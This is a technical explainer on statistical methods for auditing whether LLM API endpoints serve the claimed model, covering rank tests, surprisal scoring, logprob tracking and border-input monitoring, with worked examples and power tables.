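Simulating extra replies from the reference solves part of the problem by showing how often two of its replies match, but the same rate for the endpoint is still unknown. Suppose the reference answers "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time, so that two of its replies match 58% of the time. An endpoint that always answers "Yes" matches the reference 70% of the time, so it appears more similar to the reference than the reference's own replies are to each other. Repeating the prompt reveals the difference, because the endpoint's replies all match each other and the MMD is 0.58 + 1 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.18.

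Sampling each prompt repeatedly uses up the query budget quickly. When Zhu and colleagues ran MET as a baseline, they divided its 100 calls among 10 prompts, while their own test, RUT, covered 100 prompts. *API-TAIL* used two replies per prompt on each side in its main comparison, so each side had one pair per prompt, as in the worked example. Extra reference replies are a poor substitute for calls to the endpoint. When Gao and colleagues kept the endpoint's sample at 250 replies and increased the reference sample from 250 to 10,000, power improved only slightly.

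Repetition also makes an audit easier to recognise, because many providers already detect repeated text to reuse earlier computation (prompt caching). Zhu and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could use this detection to send the audit's requests to the real model.

Gao and colleagues also tried tests that use a local copy's probabilities. These tests compared how often each reply appeared with how often the probabilities predicted it would. The best of them beat their sample-only counterparts with fewer than 1,000 replies but did worse with more. This is probably because they used only the probabilities of replies that had appeared, since computing the probability of every possible reply is infeasible.

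## Scoring returned text with a local copy of the model

An auditor with a local copy of the claimed model can score each reply by how typical it is of that model. The rank-based uniformity test (RUT) from Zhu and colleagues compares this score with the scores of 100 replies from the local copy. API-TAIL (October 2026) compares it with the score expected from the copy's probabilities. Unlike MET, both methods need only one call to the endpoint per prompt.

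### Turning a reply into a rank

To run RUT, the auditor takes a set of ordinary user prompts and sends each one to the endpoint once and to the local copy 100 times. The auditor then scores all 101 replies to each prompt with the local copy. Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts per audit, a temperature of 0.5 and replies of at most 30 tokens.

At each position in a reply, the local copy ranks every token in its vocabulary from most to least likely. The log-rank score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the reply's tokens. A reply whose four tokens have ranks 1, 1, 2 and 1 scores 0.17, and one with ranks 1, 1, 200 and 1 scores 1.32. A high score means that the reply contains tokens the claimed model would rarely choose.

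The auditor then works out where the endpoint's reply falls among the local ones:

r = (a + U × b) / 100

Here a is the number of local replies that score lower than the endpoint's reply, b is the number with the same score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that the auditor draws for each prompt. If 62 of 100 local replies score lower, 4 have the same score, and U is 0.5, then r = (62 + 0.5 × 4) / 100 = 0.64.

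The random number U breaks ties, which are common. Every reply made up entirely of the copy's first choices scores 0, and many short replies will do so at a temperature of 0.5. Without U, these ties would all produce the same rank, and an endpoint serving the claimed model could fail the test.

If the endpoint serves the claimed model, its reply comes from the same distribution as the 100 local replies and is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. The ranks from many prompts should then spread evenly between 0 and 1. This holds whether a prompt asks for a poem or the answer to a sum, so the auditor can pool ranks across different kinds of prompts.

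### Testing whether the ranks are even

RUT checks the spread with the Cramér–von Mises test, whose statistic is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ )²

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. The term (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that rank would fall if the spread were perfectly even. With five prompts, the even positions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the actual ranks are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, then ω² is about 0.32. An honest endpoint exceeds roughly 0.46 in 5% of audits, so these five replies are not enough to reject it. Twenty replies that lean the same way would give about 1.2, which is.

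For large samples, the distribution of ω² under the null hypothesis does not depend on the distribution being tested (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Cramér–von Mises test*). The auditor can therefore look up the threshold instead of estimating it by shuffling.

RUT can detect the yes-or-no endpoint that MET missed with one reply per prompt. The claimed model answered "Yes" 70% of the time and the endpoint always did. "Yes" is the likelier word, so it has the lower score. The endpoint's reply therefore ties with about 70 of the local replies and scores higher than none, which makes r equal to 0.7 × U. No rank exceeds 0.7, and over 100 such prompts ω² averages about 3.

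A test that uses one reply per prompt can miss an endpoint that never varies its answer to a given prompt. For example, an endpoint that gave a fixed "Yes" to 70 of the prompts and a fixed "No" to the other 30 would produce evenly spread ranks and pass. A customer who never repeats a prompt would not notice the difference either.

### Choosing the score

In theory, RUT can detect any difference between two models if the score gives every possible reply a different number. No practical score does this, so Zhu and colleagues chose theirs by experiment. They compared the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the reply's probability), the average token rank, the log-rank, the entropy (how uncertain the local copy was about the next token) and the ratio of log-likelihood to log-rank.

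*DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) introduced that ratio to tell machine-written text from human writing. The ratio beat the plain log-rank by 1.3 to 8.3 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100), depending on the dataset.

Zhu and colleagues ran 500 trials for each pair of models. In each trial they picked 10 random prompts from WildChat, collected 50 replies per prompt from each model, and measured how well each score separated the two sets. The log-rank most consistently gave the AUROC values farthest from 0.5, ahead of the ratio. Evidently, the score that best detects machine-written text is not the best at detecting a slightly altered copy of the same model. They later tested RUT on the same models, so choosing the score from these trials may have made the published results look slightly better.

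RUT reacts to changes in temperature and in the cut-off for unlikely tokens. Zhu and colleagues consider this useful, because customers who can set these values should get what they set. But this sensitivity also risks false alarms. When Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, used a plain likelihood score in a similar rank test, the test rejected a genuine model in every session after only the temperature had changed.

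### Why ranks miss a small share of substitutes

RUT weakens quickly when the provider diverts only some of the requests. Zhu and colleagues show that the number of calls it needs is inversely proportional to the squared gap between the actual distribution of ranks and a uniform one. If the provider diverts a fraction ε of requests, that number therefore grows as 1/ε², as it does for MET.

By a rough calculation for 200 calls, an honest endpoint has an average ω² of about 0.17. If 10% of the replies come from a substitute and fall evenly across the upper half of the ranks, the average rises only to about 0.33. This is below the threshold of 0.46, so most audits would miss the substitution. Even if every substitute reply scored above all 100 local ones, the average would be only about 0.83.

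One problem with ranks is that they have a maximum. A reply that scores just above all the local replies gets the same rank as one that the claimed model is very unlikely to have written, even though an endpoint serving that model will occasionally produce the first kind.

### Measuring surprise against expectation

API-TAIL keeps the information about how far out a reply lies. It starts from the surprisal of each token, which is the negative logarithm of the token's probability under the local copy, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. Some surprise is normal, particularly in open-ended text, and the copy's probabilities show how much to expect. For each position t, the auditor computes the surprisal sₜ of the returned token, the average surprisal Hₜ that the copy's own choices would have there, and the variance σₜ² of that surprisal. For the whole reply:

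S = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ)

V = Σₜ σₜ²

z = S / √V

S is the excess surprisal, V is its expected variance, and z is the excess in units of its standard deviation. If the claimed model wrote the reply at the temperature used for the calculation, z should be near 0 and only rarely above 3.

In a simplified example, every position in a 30-token reply has the same probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% for the three tokens in the vocabulary. The surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, with an average of 0.83 and a variance of 0.42. V is then 12.7 and √V is 3.57. A reply with 20 of the most likely token, 7 of the middle one and 3 of the least likely has an S of 0.26 and a z of 0.07. A reply with 12, 9 and 9 of these tokens has an S of 14.3 and a z of 4.0, a value the claimed model would hardly ever produce.

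With a real vocabulary, a single word can have the same effect. A token to which the copy gives a probability of one in a million has a surprisal of 13.8, which would raise z to about 3.6 in an otherwise average reply with this variance. In a 400-token reply, the same word would add only about 1 to z because √V is larger. But if another model's word choices are a little surprising throughout, S grows in proportion to the reply's length while √V grows only with its square root, so longer replies should usually make a substitute easier to detect.

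Fast-DetectGPT, which detects machine-written text, uses the same quantity with its sign reversed and the temperature fixed at 1. It flags text that is too typical of a model, whereas API-TAIL flags text that is too surprising.

### Fitting one temperature to the batch

An honest provider may use a different temperature from the one the auditor assumed, which makes every z-score inaccurate. API-TAIL therefore estimates the temperature from the replies. It computes z for each reply at 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature at which the batch's z-scores sum closest to zero. This also corrects for much of the effect of other settings, such as a default system prompt, as long as they shift all the replies in roughly the same way.

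A substitute that answers only some of the queries shifts only some of the scores. Suppose that 180 of 200 replies come from the claimed model, with an average z of 0, and 20 come from a substitute, with an average z of 4, so the overall average is 0.4. A slightly higher temperature makes unusual words less surprising and lowers the scores. If it lowers them all by 0.4, the overall average becomes 0, but the substitute's replies still average 3.6. Only a much higher temperature could bring those 20 replies down to 0, and it would push the other 180 far below 0, so it would not be the fitted value.

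In *API-TAIL*, the average fitted temperature rose only from 0.498 to 0.567 when replies from the previous release of the open model Qwen3.8-27B replaced a tenth of its short replies. For long replies, it rose from 0.849 to 0.869.

This reasoning depends on the claimed model having written most of the batch. If a substitute wrote every reply, the fit would be centred on the substitute's scores, and a substitute that writes consistently might produce few outliers. *API-TAIL* reports substitution rates only up to 25%, so an auditor who suspects complete replacement has more reason to use RUT or MET.

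### Counting the replies that remain atypical

After the fit, the auditor counts the replies with z above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold. If z followed a normal distribution, an honest batch of 200 would contain 0.27 such replies on average. Thresholds are much higher in practice because system prompts, penalties on repeated words and similar settings give some honest replies a high z even after the fit. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the same procedure on local replies under a range of legitimate configurations and uses the highest threshold that any of them requires. For batches of 200, this gave thresholds between 5 and 8.

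With a threshold of 7, the test flags the endpoint only if at least 8 of the 200 replies are atypical, meaning they score above 3. At a substitution rate of 10%, the substitute writes about 20 of the replies, so about 40% of those must score above 3 if none of the honest replies do. That share rises to 80% at a 5% rate and falls to 16% at 25%. A substitute that differs only slightly from the claimed model can therefore go undetected at a low substitution rate and be obvious at a higher one.

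API-TAIL computes each score over the full vocabulary, one reply at a time, with deterministic arithmetic, so two auditors with the same replies, weights and threshold will reach the same verdict. In RUT, the local replies and the values of U vary from run to run, so a borderline endpoint can pass one run and fail the next.

### Power by substitute, rate and budget

*API-TAIL* tested the method on two claimed models, Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and used a fixed temperature of 0.5. Long replies had up to 400 tokens and used each provider's default settings, as most customers do. The paper ran 1,000 simulated audits per setting, each randomly mixing substitute models' replies from real endpoints with replies from a local copy of the claimed model. The power figures therefore describe artificial mixtures, not cases where a provider was caught substituting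 models.

Each cell below gives the power in percent for 100, 200 and 400 calls. With 200 calls, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 endpoints that *API-TAIL* classed as clearly honest.

| Claimed model and reply length | Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party provider | 6 / 9 / 17 | 19 / 33 / 62 | 40 / 73 / 96 |
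| | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 7 / 11 / 22 | 26 / 42 / 71 | 54 / 78 / 98 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 14 / 23 / 49 | 47 / 73 / 96 | 85 / 98 / 100 |
| | Qwen3.8-Flash | 20 / 29 / 57 | 53 / 83 / 98 | 93 / 100 / 100 |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52 / 76 / 96 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party provider | 13 / 19 / 30 | 41 / 69 / 93 | 82 / 98 / 100 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 7 / 7 |
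| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 49 / 74 / 92 | 94 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| | Qwen3.8-Flash | 40 / 69 / 88 | 88 / 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73 / 94 / 100 | 99 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 12 / 29 / 51 | 56 / 89 / 100 | 99 / 100 / 100 |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33 / 56 / 86 | 91 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 28 / 54 / 78 | 87 / 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
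| Gemma-4-31B, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 76 / 95 / 100 | 98 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78 / 96 / 100 | 99 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 77 / 96 / 100 | 99 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

The most useful rows for a customer are probably those for cheaper models from the same family. Qwen3.8-Flash is a smaller sibling of the claimed model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B are mixture-of-experts models, which cost less to run because they use only part of their weights for each token. With 200 calls, API-TAIL detected a 10% share of these siblings in 73% to 100% of audits. Models from other families were even easier to detect.

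Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model at the same size, was the hardest substitute to detect. It was the substitute in all three settings where power at 10% and 200 calls was below 69%. The motive for this substitution is also the least obvious, since an older model of the same size should cost about as much to run. A provider might just not have upgraded.

API-TAIL detected short replies from the developer's own platform slightly more often than short replies from the third party's copy of the same model. On long replies from the developer's platform, its power never exceeded 7%, and doubling the calls from 200 to 400 did not raise it. *API-TAIL* does not explain why power was so low on long replies. The short-reply tests fixed the sampling settings and the long-reply tests left them to each provider, so the developer's defaults are a likelier explanation than the weights.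 For instance, a default that excluded unlikely words would remove much of the evidence that the method counts. Failing to detect a difference on long replies therefore does not rule out the previous release.

Smaller substitution rates take many more calls to detect. For short replies, power with 400 calls at a 5% substitution rate was within 5 percentage points of power with 100 calls at 10% for seven of the eight substitutes. Halving the rate thus roughly quadrupled the number of calls needed, as it would for a test that compares averages. A test based on atypical responses can need fewer calls than this only if honest endpoints almost never produce such responses, and a threshold of 7 in 200 is not that strict. Longer replies are often a cheaper way to raise power than more calls. With 100 calls and 5% of the replies from Gemma-4-26B-A4B, power was 12% for short replies and 76% for long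 ones. API charges for a 200-call audit ranged from under 1 cent to about 16 cents.

API-TAIL is a poor test for compressed weights. With short replies, it flagged at most 1.3% of audits of endpoints that advertised 4-bit weights. RUT can detect 4-bit copies of some models, but it had little success with 8-bit copies of Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

### What each part of API-TAIL contributes

*API-TAIL* also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time, recalibrated the threshold each time, and remeasured power with 200 calls and a 10% substitution rate. The substitutes were the third party's Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

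Maximum likelihood, the usual way to estimate a temperature, chooses the value that makes the replies most probable. This makes the values of S sum to zero, whereas API-TAIL makes the values of z sum to zero. Since S equals √V times z, long and open-ended replies have more influence on the likelihood estimate, while API-TAIL weights all replies equally. The two estimates hardly differ. With a tenth of the replies substituted, they were 0.561 and 0.567 for short Qwen replies, and 0.867 and 0.869 for long ones.

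Yet power with the likelihood fit was lower by 22 percentage points for short Qwen replies, 63 for long Qwen replies and 9 for short Gemma replies. Under unusual but legitimate settings, such as a penalty on repeated words, the likelihood fit left more honest replies with scores above 3, so the threshold had to be higher. For long Qwen replies, the threshold rose from 5 to 10 and power fell from 69% to about 6%. For long Gemma replies, the threshold stayed at 5 and power at 100%.

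When the temperature was fixed at 1, the threshold had to allow for every legitimate temperature at once, and power fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and reply length. In the fourth, short Gemma replies, fitting the temperature instead made no significant difference.

The other important choice was to score the whole vocabulary. *API-TAIL* tested giving the auditor only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. This made no difference for short replies, but power dropped from 69% to 8% for long Qwen replies. The tokens that reveal a substitute often rank below the claimed model's top 20, so a short list omits them. Restricting the scores to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability also lowered power, by 30 to 83 percentage points in the three combinations where it was high enough to fall, although that variant also changed which positions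 counted.

### When the weights are not public

RUT and API-TAIL are both limited to models with public weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites this limit of RUT in arguing for an audit that uses only returned text.

The ranking step in RUT can be adapted to closed models because it works with any score and any source of reference replies. Tian's test, LINEUP, uses this kind of ranking to audit relays that serve the first few turns of a conversation with the claimed model and then switch to a cheaper one. The substitute tends to imitate the style of the earlier turns, so a classifier with a fixed cut-off often misses it. LINEUP instead sends the same conversation to the developer's endpoint to collect reference replies, scores all the replies with a classifier trained to recognise which model wrote a text, and ranks the relay's reply among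 the references.

Official calls cost money, and Tian used only 4 per reply where RUT uses 100 local ones. With so few references, the auditor has to count the audited reply as part of its own line-up:

r = (a + U × (b + 1)) / (m + 1)

where m is the number of references. With 100 references this barely matters, and the rank of 0.64 from the RUT example becomes 0.639. With 4 references and RUT's original formula, an honest reply would get a rank of exactly 0 about one time in five, which would look like overwhelming evidence.

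In LINEUP, a low rank means that a reply is unlike the claimed model's. Under the corrected formula, a reply that scores below all 4 references gets a random rank between 0 and 0.2. That rank is below 0.05 only a quarter of the time, so even a completely different model would fail a one-reply audit at most 25% of the time. LINEUP therefore combines evidence from several turns. In tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with six pairs of claimed model and substitute, it detected 81% of the substituted conversations after four turns and flagged 5.6% of the honest ones. The 16 official calls cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol.

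These references become outdated quickly. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days after the audited replies, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. Tian advises collecting them within the same minute as the reply. A local copy does not change between audits, which is one reason to prefer it when the weights are public.

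## Monitoring one endpoint over time with one-token queries

Logprob tracking (LT) and black-box border input tracking (B3IT) both compare an endpoint with its past behavior. They are cheap enough to run every hour because each call sends a prompt of one or two tokens and generates a single token.

### Averaging log-probabilities

For LT, the auditor sends the letter "x" N times on each of two dates. Chauvin and colleagues used N = 10 in their experiments. Each reply lists logprobs for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so a token near the bottom may appear in some lists and not in others. LT gives a missing token the lowest logprob in that reply's list. The true value can't be higher, so this step usually understates a change.

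The auditor then averages each token's logprob over the N calls and compares the averages:

S = (1/K) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

K is the number of different tokens in all the lists, āᵢ is token i's average on the first date, and b̄ᵢ is its average on the second. Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.40 and −2.60 in May and −0.56, −1.31 and −2.57 in June. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.03, so S is 0.06.

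A permutation test on the same 2N replies shows whether 0.06 is large relative to the endpoint's normal logprob fluctuations. Each shuffle moves whole replies, so the test does not have to assume that the tokens in a reply fluctuate independently. They are dependent because the probabilities must add up to 1.

Averaging reduces noise because random errors partly cancel. Suppose a single logprob fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an update shifts its true value by 0.1. One call before the update and one after can't show the shift, because their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. With 24 calls on each side, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.029, and the shift is about 3.5 times as large.

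Detecting a small change takes far fewer calls with logprobs than by counting answers. Suppose an update raises the probability of an answer from 20% to 21%. An auditor who sees only the answers needs about 10,000 calls to detect this with 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. The logprob of that answer rises by 0.05, so an auditor who sees logprobs with noise of 0.1 per call needs only 26 calls.

The choice of prompt hardly matters. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts of 1.5 to 33 tokens, and the longest had an AUROC only about one percentage point higher than the shortest. They mixed the test prompts with 48 prompts from real conversations to reproduce the noise that other customers' requests add to logprobs. An arbitrary letter works as the prompt because fine-tuning or quantisation usually alters all of a model's weights, which shifts its probabilities on every prompt.

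Some updates are much smaller than others. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. After one training step on a small Qwen model, the distance between the old and new weights was about 3,000 times smaller with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning. LT and the two competing methods in the study all had trouble detecting LoRA updates.

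LT also misses changes that affect only later tokens. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the token that ends a reply more likely, which might leave the first token's probabilities unchanged. A provider could also store the logprobs for very short prompts and keep returning them after an update. Chauvin and colleagues expect such caching would force auditors to use longer and more expensive prompts.

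### Why a 5% test is useless every hour

An auditor who runs LT hourly and flags every p-value below 5% will get about 438 false alarms a year from an endpoint that never changes. Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule when they monitored 189 real endpoints. Every hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them, and they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They calculated the average and standard deviation over 100 values.

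The first condition alone makes the monitor miss most small updates. An S of 1.0 means that the typical token's logprob has changed by 1, which multiplies or divides its probability by about 2.7. LT can detect a single step of fine-tuning in a laboratory comparison, but a monitor with this threshold almost certainly can't. The rule suits someone who watches many endpoints and has no time to check doubtful alarms. A customer with one important endpoint could set a lower threshold and check each alarm with a second, larger sample.

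The 24-hour windows also delay the alarm, because S reaches its full size only once the later window lies entirely after the change. But because each window covers a whole day, a daily cycle in server load affects both windows equally.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

B3IT uses only the returned token, which ordinarily contains very little information, so it chooses prompts for which a tiny change in the model causes a large change in the answers.

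Suppose two tokens have exactly the same logit after a prompt, and an update raises the first token's logit by 0.1. At temperature 1, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 52.5%, and an auditor needs about 2,500 calls to detect the change. Softmax divides logits by the temperature, so a lower temperature magnifies the difference. At temperature 0.1, the probability rises to 73%, and 27 calls are enough. At 0.01, it rises to 99.995%, and six calls are enough, because a true tie gives six identical answers only 3% of the time.

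A low temperature magnifies changes only when the top two tokens are tied. If one token leads the other by 1 logit, its probability at temperature 0.1 is already 99.995%, and widening the lead to 1.1 makes no visible difference. For most prompts, a low temperature therefore hides changes.

Chauvin and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They showed that for small changes, the power of the best possible test depends on one quantity, a signal-to-noise ratio:

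SNR²(h) = (1/T²) · hᵀ Jᵀ Σ J h

Here T is the temperature and h is the direction in which the weights change. J is a matrix that records how fast each logit moves when each weight changes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the first token, which the token probabilities p determine: Σ = diag(p) − ppᵀ. The number of calls needed is inversely proportional to SNR². If only two tokens matter, the formula becomes

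SNR² = p(1 − p) d² / T²

where p is the first token's probability and d is how fast the gap between the two logits changes. With d set to 1, the values are:

| Temperature | Two tokens tied | First token ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.005 |

At temperature 1 the two prompts are almost equally useful, but at 0.1 the tied prompt needs about 5,500 times fewer calls. According to the theorem, as the temperature approaches 0, SNR² falls to 0 if exactly one token has the highest logit. If two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, SNR² grows without limit for almost every direction of change. Chauvin and colleagues call this a phase transition.

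This follows from the two-token formula. For a tie, p stays at one half as T² shrinks, so the ratio p(1 − p)/T² grows. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as exp(−g/T), where g is the first token's lead. That is much faster than T² shrinks, so the ratio falls. An auditor doesn't need to know the weights, only to find border inputs, which are prompts with ties.

### Why ties occur at all

In exact arithmetic, two logits would almost never be equal. But most providers run models in number formats with 16 bits or fewer, which keep few digits. The common format bfloat16 stores 7 bits after the leading digit, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125. Logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20. Float16 stores 10 bits, so its steps are one eighth the size.

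Rounding alone may not explain why answers vary at temperature 0, because the software picks the largest logit and would probably settle an exact tie the same way every time. The answers vary because the logits do. Thinking Machines showed that rounding errors change with the size of the batch in which a request runs. If the top two logits differ by less than this noise, the chosen token can change from call to call. The noise then plays the role of temperature in the theorem, and after an update that changes the gap by much more than the noise, the same token is chosen every time.

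Two studies of the noise support this account, though neither was about auditing. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on film reviews, text messages and trivia-style questions. Changing only the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs in bfloat16, 0.4% in float16 and none in float32. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari (2026) measured noise exactly 8 times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, and 8,192 times larger in float16 than in float32. Those ratios match the number of fraction bits each format stores.

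Near-ties in probability between the two most likely tokens are also common in reasoning models, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

More reproducible endpoints therefore have fewer border inputs. If a provider computes in float32, or uses routines whose results do not depend on batch size, B3IT will have few border inputs to use at temperature 0. Nagisettygari found that some prompt lengths produce no noise at all, so a search of one-token prompts could fail on an endpoint that has border inputs among longer ones. Nagisettygari also trained a model to keep its top two logits further apart, which cut the number of changed tokens by 35% but lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

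### Finding the prompts and storing a reference

The auditor starts with a list of strings that the model's tokenizer encodes as one token. If the tokenizer is secret, as Claude's is, strings that many public tokenizers encode as one token are a good substitute. The auditor sends each string three times at the lowest temperature and keeps the strings that produce more than one answer. On most of the commercial endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tested, this search took fewer than 1,500 calls.

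Three calls to an evenly tied prompt have a 3/4 probability of detecting it. If a fraction f of the strings are border inputs and the auditor stops querying a string as soon as two answers differ, the search takes on average 4/f calls per prompt found with two calls per string and 4/f − 2/3 with up to three. If 2% of strings are border inputs, these averages are 200 and 199.3 calls, so the choice barely matters. Allowing four calls per string is better only if more than three quarters of the strings are border inputs.

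The search also selects some prompts whose answers are far from equally likely. A prompt that gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time has a 14% chance of giving both in three calls. The auditor therefore sends each chosen prompt another 50 times and stores the answers as the reference.

Each later test sends 5 prompts 3 times each, for 15 calls in all. In the experiments, 5 prompts with 10 calls each worked better than 1 prompt with 50 calls. An update may move one prompt's two tied logits by nearly the same amount, which leaves the tie in place, but it is much less likely to do so for all five prompts.

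### Error rates for a two-way tie

The simplest rule is to flag the endpoint if the set of answers to a prompt differs from the reference set. The 50 reference calls will almost certainly have recorded both tied answers. After a change that breaks the tie, the endpoint returns only one of them, so this rule hardly ever misses such a change.

The errors are nearly all false alarms. If the endpoint has not changed, each of three new calls returns one of the two tied answers with probability 1/2 each. All three calls agree with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, and the auditor then wrongly concludes that an answer has disappeared. The published pseudocode flags a change if any prompt shows a mismatch. With five evenly tied prompts and three calls each, it would flag an unchanged endpoint in 1 − (3/4)⁵ ≈ 76% of tests.

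Requiring all five prompts to show a single answer lowers the false-alarm rate to (1/4)⁵ = 1/1024. At one test an hour, or 8,760 a year, this still produces about nine false alarms a year for each endpoint.

For their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues used a score in place of a yes-or-no rule. The total variation distance compares how often each answer occurs in the reference and in the new sample:

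TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two frequencies of answer i. With an evenly split reference, new answers that split 2 to 1 give a TV of 0.17, and three identical answers give 0.5. The auditor averages the TV over the prompts. For evenly tied prompts, the average on an unchanged endpoint reaches 0.5 only when all five prompts show a single answer, so a threshold of 0.5 has the same false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000.

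Both rules work less well when ties are uneven. If a prompt's answers split 80 to 20, three calls all return the same answer 52% of the time. With five such prompts, the all-agree rule would flag an unchanged endpoint in 3.8% of tests, or 333 times a year. The TV threshold avoids most of these false alarms but can miss real changes, because switching to always giving the more common answer produces a TV of only 0.2. An auditor should therefore search for more than five border inputs and keep the ones whose 50 reference answers split most evenly.

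A new answer is stronger evidence of a change than a missing one, which is common by chance, as the 1/4 shows. Even if the model occasionally gives a third answer, the chance that this answer is absent from all 50 reference calls and then appears at least once in three new calls is at most about 2% per prompt. This difference matters most for partial substitution. If a provider diverts 10% of requests at random, at least one of the 15 calls reaches the substitute in 79% of tests, but the split between the two usual answers hardly changes. The clue would be an occasional unfamiliar answer, which a rule based on the average TV would probably miss.

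### Requiring a change to persist

Chauvin and colleagues tested each monitored endpoint once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average TV stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four days. Under the assumptions above, the probability that an unchanged endpoint would exceed the threshold on four given consecutive days is about one in a trillion.

That figure is too optimistic because it treats the calls as independent. The answers to a border input vary with server load, and three calls sent in the same second may run under the same load, or even in the same batch, in which case they will agree more than 1/4 of the time. A reference collected in one quiet hour may also differ from the endpoint's behaviour at midday. Spreading the 50 reference calls over a day or more, and the three test calls over several minutes, should reduce both problems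 without adding calls.

An auditor using a four-day rule can't report a change before the fourth day and will miss any fault that the provider repairs within three. An auditor who needs a faster warning could test hourly and require two alarms in a row. If the tests were independent, this would give one false alarm in about 120 years, but consecutive hours are less independent than consecutive days.

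A more formal solution exists. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test that an auditor can run for as long as they like without raising the overall false-alarm rate. It works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each new observation that the model has changed. The odds are fair if it hasn't, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth W ever reaches a high value:

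P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% for the whole life of the monitor, the auditor flags a change when W reaches 20.

Richter and colleagues score each reply for some behaviour, such as toxicity, and train a small neural network on earlier scores to place the bets. Making the bets slightly unfavourable to the gambler lets the auditor ignore changes below a chosen size. When they removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B almost 80% of the time, within 2,000 replies per test. False alarms stayed below 5%. But the test needed hundreds of prompts with full replies, so it costs far more than 15 one-token calls.

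An auditor could place similar bets on border inputs. Three calls to an evenly tied prompt agree with probability ¼, so multiplying the wealth by 2.5 when they agree and by 0.5 when they don't is a fair bet (¼ × 2.5 + ¾ × 0.5 = 1). If a change makes each of the five prompts always return one answer, one test multiplies the wealth by about 98, enough for an alarm if monitoring has just begun.

Detection is much slower after a long period without a change. On an unchanged endpoint, the wealth typically loses about three quarters of its value with each test, and after 30 such tests it would take about 11 tests of a changed endpoint to bring it up to 20. A CUSUM chart, a tool from factory quality control that Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying with LT, avoids this delay by keeping the running total from falling below its starting point. This gives up the lifetime guarantee on false alarms,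 which will recur, but the auditor can set the threshold to make them as rare as necessary.

### Which endpoints have border inputs

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 inexpensive endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. The number of endpoints with enough border inputs depended only slightly on the effort:

| Search | At least 1 border input | At least 5 |
|---|---|---|
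| 1,000 prompts, no reasoning | 95 (73%) | 86 (66%) |
| 2,000 prompts, no reasoning | 99 (76%) | 90 (69%) |
| 2,000 prompts, with reasoning where the endpoint requires it | 102 (78%) | 91 (69%) |

The standard test uses five prompts, so 69% is the more relevant figure for an auditor who wants the error rates above. An earlier search of 93 endpoints, some of them expensive, found border inputs on only 53 (57%).

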